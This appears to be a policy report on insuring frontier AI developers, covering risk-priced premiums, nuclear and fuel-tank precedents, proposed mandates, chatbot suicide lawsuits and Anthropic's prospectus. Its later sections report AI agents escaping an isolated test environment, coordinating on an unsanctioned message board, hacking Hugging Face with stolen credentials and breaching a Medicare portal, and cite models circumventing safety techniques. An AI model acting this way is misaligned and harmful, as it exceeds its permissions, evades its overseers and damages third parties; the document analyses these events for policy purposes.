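An insurance requirement would make a frontier developer pay for its risks every year, whether or not it had an accident. It would also give victims a source of money beyond the developer's own assets. A developer that could not pay for a disaster has little reason to buy such insurance voluntarily, because the premiums would mostly cover other people's losses that it would not otherwise pay for.

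### How premiums can reward care

Suppose a strictly liable developer runs a 1% yearly risk of a $10 billion accident, and $30 million a year of extra monitoring would halve that risk. These figures are invented. The table shows how much the monitoring would save the developer each year. The last two columns assume a policy that covers the whole $10 billion. In one, the premium is flat, meaning every developer pays the same amount, and in the other it equals what the insurer expects to pay out for that developer.

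| Developer's assets | No insurance | Flat premium | Premium priced by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million | Nothing | $50 million |
| $1 billion | $5 million | Nothing | $50 million |

The poorer developer buys the monitoring only if the insurer prices by risk, because monitoring then cuts its premium from $100 million to $50 million. The richer developer would buy the monitoring without insurance, but a flat premium gives it a reason to stop. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss.

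An insurance requirement improves safety only if the insurer can tell a careful developer from a careless one, charges them different prices and keeps monitoring them after selling the policy. Monitoring can work well where the insurer has good data. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let insurers track their driving in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average and became 30% safer. Insurers can also require a particular precaution before selling a policy, as many cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication.

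The insurer must also have its own money at stake. The legal research group LawAI points out that insurers reduce risk because it is profitable. Once an insurer has sold a policy, each accident avoided saves it a payout. This incentive disappears if a developer insures itself through a captive, an insurance company it owns, because the premium only moves between the developer's own accounts.

A premium can also correct for optimism. A manager who thought the risk was a tenth of its true size would normally reject the monitoring. But the insurer would charge $100 million without it and $50 million with it, so monitoring would still reduce the premium by $50 million. Trout thinks that for the largest developers, insurance would do more good by correcting optimism and short-term thinking than by adding funds.

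### When the loss is larger than the policy

A premium can reflect only the part of a loss that the policy covers. If a disaster would cost $5 trillion and the policy pays at most $10 billion, the policy covers no more than 0.2% of the loss. At a 0.1% yearly risk of such a disaster, the insurer would expect to pay at most $10 million a year, while the expected harm would be $5 billion a year.

The precaution from the earlier example, which costs $400 million a year and halves this risk, would reduce the premium by only $5 million. That saving would raise the most a strictly liable developer with $500 billion of its own at stake would pay for the precaution from $250 million to $255 million, which is still too little. The developer would need about $300 billion of cover before the precaution was worth buying. That is 15 times the $20 billion maximum that commercial insurers could provide,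 and more than a quarter of the roughly $1.1 trillion in capital that Trout finds backs all American property and casualty policies.

Insurers usually charge more than the expected loss for a risk they don't understand. According to Trout's industry contacts, a few insurers might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe coverage for 6% to 10% of the limit per year. At 6%, a $10 billion policy would cost $600 million a year, and a two-thirds discount would save the developer $400 million, enough to pay for the precaution. But the premium is that high mostly because the insurer doesn't understand the risk, and an insurer that can't measure the risk has no basis for offering the discount.

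The requirement would be far more useful for smaller catastrophes. If a developer with $5 billion caused a $20 billion accident, a $10 billion policy would raise the victims' recovery from $5 billion to $15 billion. But if the policy paid first, the developer would pay only its premium for accidents of up to $10 billion. Trout reports that Weil would rather have the insurance pay only after the company's own assets have run out, so that the company still has something to lose.

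### Fuel tanks under gas stations

The best evidence for an insurance requirement comes from underground fuel tanks, which can leak into drinking water. Federal rules from 1988 made tank owners prove they could pay for a leak. Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* explains that owners could buy at least $1 million of insurance per occurrence or join a state program with comparable coverage. Most owners use one of these options, according to the EPA (2014). Many states funded their programs with gasoline taxes, so an owner with a rusting 30-year-old tank got the same nearly free coverage as an owner with a new one.

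Michigan required tank owners to carry private insurance, while Indiana and Illinois continued to rely on state programs, according to R Street Institute's *Insurance markets in environmental regulation*. This difference let economists compare the two approaches. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, by Yin, Kunreuther and Matthew White, studied individual facilities over 14 years and found that replacing a state program with private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%. In one state, this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and avoided more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace the tanks most likely to leak.

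Other policies did less well. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, argue that fines after a leak do not deter small firms that can escape them through bankruptcy, and that safety rules fail because regulators cannot afford to monitor every firm.

But fuel tanks are much easier to insure than frontier models. Each prevented leak saved about $130,000 on average, so a $1 million policy could cover a typical leak several times over. Insurers also had records of thousands of past leaks, and could learn a lot about a tank's risk from its age and construction. Nobody has comparable records for AI systems that escape from tests. As with the Texas oil wells, part of the improvement came from shutting down the worst equipment.

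Trout cites research in which companies insured against small, frequent pollution sometimes took less care, but finds that insurance had better results for larger accidents such as oil spills and tank leaks.

### Doubts about insurers as regulators

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm but doubt that they do so reliably. One reason, in Trout's account of their work, is competition. If an insurer spent $20 million learning how to keep AI agents inside a test environment and taught its customers to do it, a competitor that had spent nothing could offer those safer customers a lower premium. Insurers may also win business by charging too little, or help customers look more careful in their paperwork than they are.

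The skeptics' most relevant example is cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked few probing questions about security and often reimbursed ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Allen (2026) largely accepts this criticism and blames the lack of shared incident data and of any way to verify customers' security.

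Trout is more positive about cyber insurers. The NotPetya attack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only about 32% of their premiums that year. This shows only that insurers charged enough in total and limited what they covered. Deterrence depends on charging careless customers more than careful ones, and Trout concedes that the totals provide little evidence of whether insurers do this. Trout adds that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and the uses of its products, could discourage the company from expanding too fast.

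Trout, who works for an AI insurer, also looked at how insurers had handled other rare disasters. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport then had to pay more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. In the Covid pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, but business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily.

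Trout concludes that insurers can price dangers they have thought of, even with little data, but not dangers that never occurred to them. Insurers have at least thought of engineered pathogens and escaping AI agents. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes a continuing dispute over whether thinking of a danger is enough to price it, since frontier AI has almost no record of losses. Some writers suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds would bring in more capital, but buyers would still need someone to estimate the risk.

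### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring a technology that might cause a catastrophe. In the 1950s, utilities did not want to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer enough of it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065. The act requires the owner of a large reactor to carry insurance, makes all the owners contribute after a serious accident and caps what they owe. These are the current amounts:

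| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | Up to $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all large reactors, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion in total |
| Above the cap | Nobody automatically; Congress decides whether to provide more | No fixed amount |

The owners can pay the second layer over several years, at no more than about $25 million per reactor per year. They may also owe a 5% surcharge, which brings the total to around $16 billion. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant. Insurers paid about $71 million from the first layer after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and no accident has yet required the second.

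If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides that a release of radiation is serious enough, nuclear companies lose most of their legal defenses, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The companies' insurance covers their suppliers and contractors too, so victims can be paid without first working out which company caused the accident. The NRC also sets safety rules, inspects plants and refuses to license large reactors without proof of insurance.

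American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurers, sells the first layer of liability coverage. Its engineers inspect each plant, and the results affect the premium. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by its customers, mainly covers damage to the plants themselves. Trout reports that the mutual requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body. When a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer once ignored warnings, the institute shared those warnings with the board and the NRC, which led to both executives being fired.

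The insurers seem to have judged the danger well. Trout reports that in 1981, researchers calculated from the premiums that insurers expected one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation. The main government study had estimated one per 20,000 years. A 1992 review found that the insurers had been closer. The pool's safety scores also tend to agree with those of the NRC and the institute. This is impressive for a risk with so few past accidents, but it does not show how much insurance and the regulator each contributed to the industry's safety record.

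The insurers also protected themselves by keeping their coverage limits low. Trout finds that the pool offers little more coverage, adjusted for inflation, than it did in 1957.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners do not have to pay for damage above it. Compensation and decontamination after the 2011 Fukushima accident have cost Japan roughly $100 billion, more than six times the American cap. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year, but in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000. The subsidy's value depends on how likely a very large accident is, and experts disagree even more about that likelihood for AI.

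Supporters of the act argue that a company facing unlimited liability can go bankrupt before fully compensating its victims, and Trout makes the same argument in defending a cap for AI developers. If a utility worth $3 billion caused a $15 billion accident, its victims would recover far more under the act than under unlimited liability.

As a deterrent, though, the second layer has a weakness similar to that of Friedman's plan for AI developers to share a bankrupt competitor's damages. The owner of the damaged reactor pays no more per reactor than its careful competitors. That owner still loses a plant that may be worth billions of dollars, but an AI developer might lose nothing comparable if its model helped a terrorist.

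The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance on the nuclear model, according to Allen. Allen objects that reactors are in about a hundred known places under one regulator, while thousands of businesses may use the same AI model and suffer from the same defect at once. This objection is good for faulty medical advice or biased hiring software, but weaker for agents that escape from a developer's own tests, because there are even fewer frontier developers than reactor owners. However, having so few developers would make each one's share larger. Five developers would have to contribute $3 billion each to raise $15 billion, about 19 times what an owner pays per reactor.

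### What a requirement for AI might look like

Trout warns that a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve almost nothing. If Congress required thousands of AI companies to carry $100 million in insurance each, but let insurers exclude catastrophes and allowed captives (insurers owned by the companies they cover), the largest developers would insure themselves and the disasters that matter most would remain uninsured.

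Trout would instead require only frontier developers to carry insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each policy would provide at least $2 billion in coverage and could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use their own captive insurers, and the insurer would need a strong credit rating. Since commercial insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they did not, the government would force insurers to create a pool like the one for nuclear power.

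In a mutual, Anthropic would share the cost of OpenAI's accidents, so it would have a reason to send its engineers to inspect OpenAI's test environments. But the companies might be reluctant to let a competitor inspect them, and antitrust law could limit what they agreed on. The mutual would also have only a few members, so one accident could use up many years of premiums.

A $2 billion policy would cover about 200 deaths at $10 million each. That would help if a young laboratory caused the accident, but Anthropic already has 65 times as much in cash. The policy would add little to what the richest developers could already pay, so the main benefit of requiring them to carry it would have to come from inspections and pricing.

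Weil proposes scaling the required insurance coverage with a model's dangerous capabilities. For example, the law might require $100 million for a model that could do little more than write convincing scams, and $10 billion for one that could help an amateur make a pathogen. A developer that could not find an insurer for the second model would have to delay releasing it or make it safer. The requirement would therefore affect when models are released, which negligence law rarely does.

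This design matches the danger better than one based on computing power or company size, but it depends on accurate tests. Outsiders would have to run those tests, because a developer could save a great deal of money by making its model look less capable than it was. The design also stops working when the potential loss exceeds what the insurance market can cover. If a model could cause a $5 trillion disaster, legislators would have to ban it or accept a policy that covered a tiny part of the loss. A ban might be the right answer, but legislators would then be making that decision when they set the required amount, rather than leaving it to insurers weighing the risk.

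### Insurers' retreat from AI

Insurers are reducing the AI risks they cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy language, introduced optional AI exclusions that took effect in January 2026. Allen reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers have filed to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. Some insurers want only the option to exclude AI risks. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

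W.R. Berkley proposed the broadest wording, which would exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A factory could lose its cover for an explosion because a plaintiff's lawyer wrongly alleged that AI had controlled a valve. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

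The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of corporate policy. In Allen's summary, there was no cover for 90 of the 112 combinations. Policies for bodily injury and physical damage offered some cover, but Trout expects existing policies to exclude acts resembling war and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they would probably not cover the regional blackout.

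Insurers are cautious for two main reasons. They can't see how a customer uses AI, and one defect in a popular model could hurt thousands of customers at once. Insurance normally works because most customers' houses do not burn down in the same year. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI, so their coverage is unclear until a court decides. Allen cites a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and others, which estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from such policies. If insurers ignore a risk when setting premiums, policyholders can't lower their premiums by reducing it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, security officers were advised to check how their policies defined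 a "user", since a definition limited to employees and contractors might exclude a rogue agent.

A few specialists sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. AIUC requires customers to meet a safety standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators test the agents every quarter. Because AIUC covers its customers' losses, it has a financial incentive to judge their risks accurately. Munich Re's product pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed target. These policies come closest to how insurance is supposed to deter harm, with inspections and conditions imposed beforehand. But they are meant mostly for ordinary business losses, and $50 million would cover only 5% of the losses from a billion-dollar catastrophe.

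Frontier developers have somewhat more coverage. OpenAI reportedly obtained up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025. At $10 million per life, that would cover 30 deaths, or 1% of the $30 billion in claims from the pathogen attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly considered captive insurers, which they would own themselves. These might help the companies organize their savings but would not add new money or an outside inspector.

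Trout gives $20 billion as the most insurance a company can buy. That figure comes from industries such as aviation, where insurers have decades of accident records, so it is a poor guide to how much AI developers can buy now.

Some expect the shortage to be temporary. Allen reports that Abraham and Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They reasoned that existing policies were already paying some claims and that a separate market would develop, as it had for cyberattacks. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, however, and the prediction is more plausible for a company whose chatbot defames someone than for a laboratory that might cause a million deaths.

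### The four CSIS proposals

Allen recommends four measures to bring insurers back, mainly to help businesses adopt AI. Whether the measures would also protect against catastrophes needs a separate assessment. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea behind one of them, paid for the research.

A national database of AI incidents is probably the most useful proposal for deterrence. Companies would report most incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, while the law would require reports of severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. If the database showed that agents escaped from one kind of test environment ten times as often as from another, an insurer could charge companies more for using the first kind. The database would also include failures that never reach a court because they hurt nobody. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standardized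 incident data, despite their doubts about insurers.

Allen would also convene federal and state officials to review the new exclusions, and would require insurers to state whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London began imposing a similar requirement for cyberattacks in 2019. Clear policies would stop companies from relying on cover they do not have, though an insurer forced to choose might exclude AI.

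Fathom's proposal would have governments license independent organizations to verify AI systems. Connecticut has authorized a pilot from July 2027. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that verifiers would need a public license and that the state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Even so, a verifier that approves a dangerous model does not have to pay for the disaster as an insurer would.

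Verification could also weaken liability. Under an Ohio bill, a verified company would be presumed not liable for the kinds of harm that the verifier had checked for. Victims could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, deceived the verifier or concealed a danger discovered later. A developer that was only careless would usually escape liability, so its insurer would have little reason to charge it more.

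Allen's remaining proposal is a federal backstop that would pay for losses above what the industry could cover. Allen prefers the Price-Anderson structure to the federal terrorism insurance program, which the July industry report criticized as a subsidy in practice. That report suggested about $500 million of private insurance, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. Allen would wait for better loss data before setting the amounts.

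The terrorism program will expire in 2027 unless Congress renews it. The think tank FDD (2025) wants Congress to use the renewal to add a similar program for cyberattacks, and argues that recoupment could reduce the cost to taxpayers to almost nothing. Recoupment usually means a later charge on policyholders. But if careful and careless companies pay the same charge, it does not reward anyone for preventing an attack.

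### The government as insurer of last resort

A government program could in principle charge each developer for the risk it creates, including the risk of losses too large for any private insurer to cover. The fee that Trout prefers to punitive damages would be compulsory for each large training run. In the $5 trillion example, the fee would be $5 billion a year for a developer that skipped the precaution and $2.5 billion for one that took it. A developer would then choose to spend $400 million on the precaution, whatever its assets.

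The government's nuclear program charged reactor owners for federal protection by multiplying each plant's maximum power by a fixed rate. An owner could reduce the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. Trout's own suggestion to base the fee for AI developers on computing power could have the same flaw unless the fee also reflected each developer's safeguards.

To estimate the risk, the government would survey independent experts and the developers themselves. Each would give an estimate and predict how the others would answer. The government would pay most for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. If people expected 10% of the experts to put a risk above one in a thousand, but 30% did, that 30% would earn a bonus. In theory, this rewards honesty as long as most participants expect the others to be honest. Developers would still want to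 understate the danger, so the government could ignore a company's answers when setting that company's fee. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Part of the revenue would go to safety research, with a matching formula that favors projects supported by several developers. The government would add $12 million to a project that received $1 million from each of four companies, but nothing to a project that received $4 million from one company. The aim is to pay for research that benefits the whole industry and that no single company would fund.

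If losses reached a few trillion dollars, the federal government could pay at least part of the compensation by borrowing or raising taxes. It could not cover a loss that money cannot compensate, and Trout accepts that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks. For such losses, the program would be a tax on dangerous activity rather than insurance.

A tax can still deter developers, because they pay it before any disaster. But nothing would correct a tax that was too low. A private insurer that underestimates hurricane risk loses money on claims and raises its prices, but a government that underestimated extinction risk would never receive a claim because no one would be left to file one. Estimates of extinction risk also vary far too much to set a usable price. If a one-in-a-million chance of extinction justifies a tax of $80 billion, as calculated earlier, a one-in-10,000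 chance justifies $8 trillion. No developer could pay $8 trillion, so a tax that high would in effect forbid the training run.

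## What AI companies have done after lawsuits and incidents

Most injury lawsuits against AI companies have involved chatbots and everyday harms. These lawsuits could still make a catastrophe less likely if the work developers do to avoid being sued also protects against larger disasters. They could also make one more likely by drawing engineers away from dangers that nobody has sued over.

### How a company divides its effort

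*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, teachers are paid according to their students' test scores. They might work harder, or they might neglect creative thinking and writing to drill what is on the test. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her geography students the answers.

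In the simplest version, the worker chooses efforts t₁ and t₂ to maximize a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the rewards for each task and C is the personal burden of working, which depends only on total effort. If a₁ is larger than a₂, the worker puts all their effort into the first task. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when an important task is impossible to measure, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage.

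Lawsuits give a developer a financial reason to prevent harms that victims can prove, and so far those are mostly everyday harms. Suppose a developer has 100 safety engineers, and the money saved by each kind of work grows with the square root of the number of engineers doing it. If both kinds of work are equally effective at saving money, the company assigns 50 engineers to everyday harms and 50 to catastrophes. If lawsuits then double the savings from preventing everyday harms, it assigns 80 to those and 20 to catastrophes.

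This result depends on the company being limited to 100 engineers. If it can hire as many as it likes at the same salary, it raises the everyday team from 50 to 200 and leaves the catastrophe team at 50. Anthropic and OpenAI have plenty of money for salaries, but few people know how to contain a capable agent, and a chief executive preparing for a trial has less time for anything else. Some diversion is therefore plausible, but outsiders can't check because developers seldom publish how they divide their safety staff.

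The model also points to remedies. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so a developer could fund a catastrophe team separately from the people who work on chatbots. An employer can also restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the neglected one. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes his move from models of performance pay to models in which firms rely heavily on such nonfinancial tools. The equivalent for AI would be a rule requiring certain precautions against catastrophe, regardless of how many chatbot lawsuits the company faces.

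### Which precautions serve both purposes

The problem disappears when the same work prevents both kinds of harm, because a reward for one then pays for the other.

| Precaution | Everyday harm it could prevent | Catastrophe it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Age checks | A 12-year-old uses a companion chatbot meant for adults | None |
| Crisis protocols | A chatbot fails to refer a suicidal user to a helpline | None |
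| Screening for help with biological weapons | Almost none | A terrorist grows a pathogen |
| Security of model weights | Few | A foreign state turns a stolen model against hospitals |
| Alignment training, which teaches a model to act as people intend | A chatbot encourages a user's delusions | Agents evade human control |
| Monitoring of agents | An agent deletes a customer's files | Agents attack a power grid |
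| Incident response | A faulty medical chatbot stays online for weeks | An attack spreads for days before anyone stops it |
| Power to delay release | A chatbot goes on sale with a known flaw | A model goes on sale with dangerous abilities |

Even the last four rows overlap only partly. Training a chatbot not to flatter its users may do little to stop an agent from hiding its actions. A monitor that looks for deleted files could miss an agent that is copying passwords. The power to delay a release probably carries over best, because whoever can overrule the launch date can do so for any danger.

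### The chatbot suits

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to one of its chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed in May 2025. The judge accepted that the app could be a product and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment. She also kept Google in the case. Google had paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and had rehired its founders, and it could pay far more in damages than a startup.

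The case never reached a jury. The parties agreed to settle, and in January 2026 the court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement covered the company, its two founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Settling may have been better for the families. But the companies did not announce what they paid, so other developers did not learn how much such a death would cost them, and no appeals court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product.

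Character.AI changed its service repeatedly while the suit was pending. When Garcia sued, the company announced pop-up messages directing users to a suicide helpline. It later introduced a separate model for teenagers, warnings after an hour of use and reports for parents. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

OpenAI responded faster after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued it in San Francisco that August (*Raine v. OpenAI*). On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The parents sought damages and a court order requiring age verification and parental controls. OpenAI introduced parental controls within about five weeks and announced a system for predicting users' ages, but it denied in court that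 ChatGPT had caused the death.

These suits probably influenced the products, since the changes came quickly and closely matched what the families had asked for. But nearly all of the changes belong in the first two rows of the table, and measures like parental controls don't prevent someone from using AI to make a pathogen.

Some of the families' allegations concerned precautions that matter for both individual and catastrophic harm. The Raines alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm, but that nobody intervened. A company that detects danger and does nothing has poor incident response, whether the danger is to one teenager or to a city. In seven more suits filed in November 2025, plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model prematurely despite internal warnings, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA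 state courts* (2025).

The claim that OpenAI rushed the launch of GPT-4o is the most promising for deterring catastrophes. OpenAI employees told the Washington Post in 2024 that the company squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic dangers into one week. If a jury made OpenAI pay for rushing that launch, the company would have a reason to schedule more time for all its tests, whereas it could add parental controls without changing its schedule.

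States have brought their own cases. Kentucky sued Character.AI and is seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, over ChatGPT's risks to the public. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state's claims include negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, and that it is seeking damages and up to $10,000 per violation. Florida also sued OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, personally, which puts his own money at stake.

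### The Hugging Face break-in

None of this prevented the Hugging Face hack in July 2026, eleven months after the Raine suit. OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but agents got out and broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

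The break-in shows that a year of litigation over chatbots had not made OpenAI's test environments secure. The suits should not be blamed for the break-in, because there is no evidence that OpenAI moved people from containing agents to building parental controls.

Within weeks, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. Meanwhile, OpenAI disclosed more incidents, and by mid-October it had described 19 cases of agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. One agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to the magazine Information Age.

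California sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the preceding weeks. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out some safeguards when it experiments with models, that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, and that swarms of agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. No court has yet tested these allegations.

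California's two main legal claims are that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. A public nuisance is conduct, such as blocking a road or polluting a river, that unreasonably interferes with rights everyone shares.

The nuisance claim would fill two gaps in the AI LEAD Act. The claim can cover an internal test because it does not require OpenAI to have sold anything. It can also address future harm. The state argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure and wants a judge to order changes before anything worse happens. In the blackout example, a state could in principle have sued over the leaky test environment before the blackout.

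Courts may not accept the public nuisance theory. California judges treated lead paint in old houses as a public nuisance and made paint companies help pay to remove it. But Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply nuisance law to opioid marketing, partly because it did not want judges managing public policy. A judge who ordered OpenAI to build a better test environment would have to decide what a good one looks like, and would probably need outside experts to check the work.

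The penalty OpenAI faces depends on how the court counts violations. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If a judge counted 80 escapes as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. If the judge counted a misleading safety promise to each of 10 million Californians as a separate violation, the maximum would be $25 billion. California courts have counted individual misleading messages before, in a case over pelvic implants that cost Johnson & Johnson about $302 million. The state also wants OpenAI's profits from the risky practices, as Boone notes, but the profit from testing a model that was not for sale would be hard to calculate.

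California called the attack "entirely foreseeable," a phrase that Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, connects to the state's allegation of poor security. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that California was singling the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. If he is right, those improvements belong in the rows that serve both purposes. They began after the attorneys general started asking questions but before California sued.

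### What Anthropic tells investors about liability

Companies rarely explain how the threat of lawsuits affects a particular decision. The closest thing to an official statement is the prospectus Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public. In a draft described in Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), the company warned that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents.

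Anthropic's contracts limit what customers can recover, but the company said those limits might not be enforceable or high enough, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It also did not know whether courts would treat an agent's actions as a product or a service, or when those actions would bind the person using the agent. For example, if an agent bought $3 million of steel that nobody wanted, the customer, the steel company and Anthropic could disagree about who had to pay.

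Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea of AI agents that "break loose" and suggested that responsibility would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, Free Press Journal reports. But he asked whether an innocent user should pay for a result nobody foresaw.

In the public version of its prospectus, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that its models were getting better at circumventing some safety techniques and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. These warnings suggest that the company's lawyers and executives understand the judgment-proof problem well, but do not show whether the company spends more on safety because of it.

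Lawsuits also seem to be only one of AI companies' worries. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier laboratory could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", as Ortutay reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Anthropic can't prevent its competitors' accidents by being careful itself, so this worry gives it more reason to support rules for everyone than to improve its own models.

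Risk factors are also peculiar evidence, because a company's lawyers list every risk they can think of. A company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus can owe shareholders money if the share price later falls. Anthropic's list runs to 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and wants a second prospectus for the public. The filing focuses on investors because they can sue over what Anthropic failed to tell them about a possible catastrophe, while the people who might die in one have no similar right to a warning.

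### Precautions that no lawsuit required

Developers have also taken precautions without first being sued over the harms involved. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively, and promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block future launches. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened its protection of model weights and its screening for help with chemical and biological weapons, though it said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these measures.

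Anthropic's most recent precaution looks more expensive. On November 30, 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company had also paused general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse.

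A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. But the company did warn investors that it might delay, restrict or cancel a release if tests showed that more work was needed, and that this could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning also makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that they were not told.

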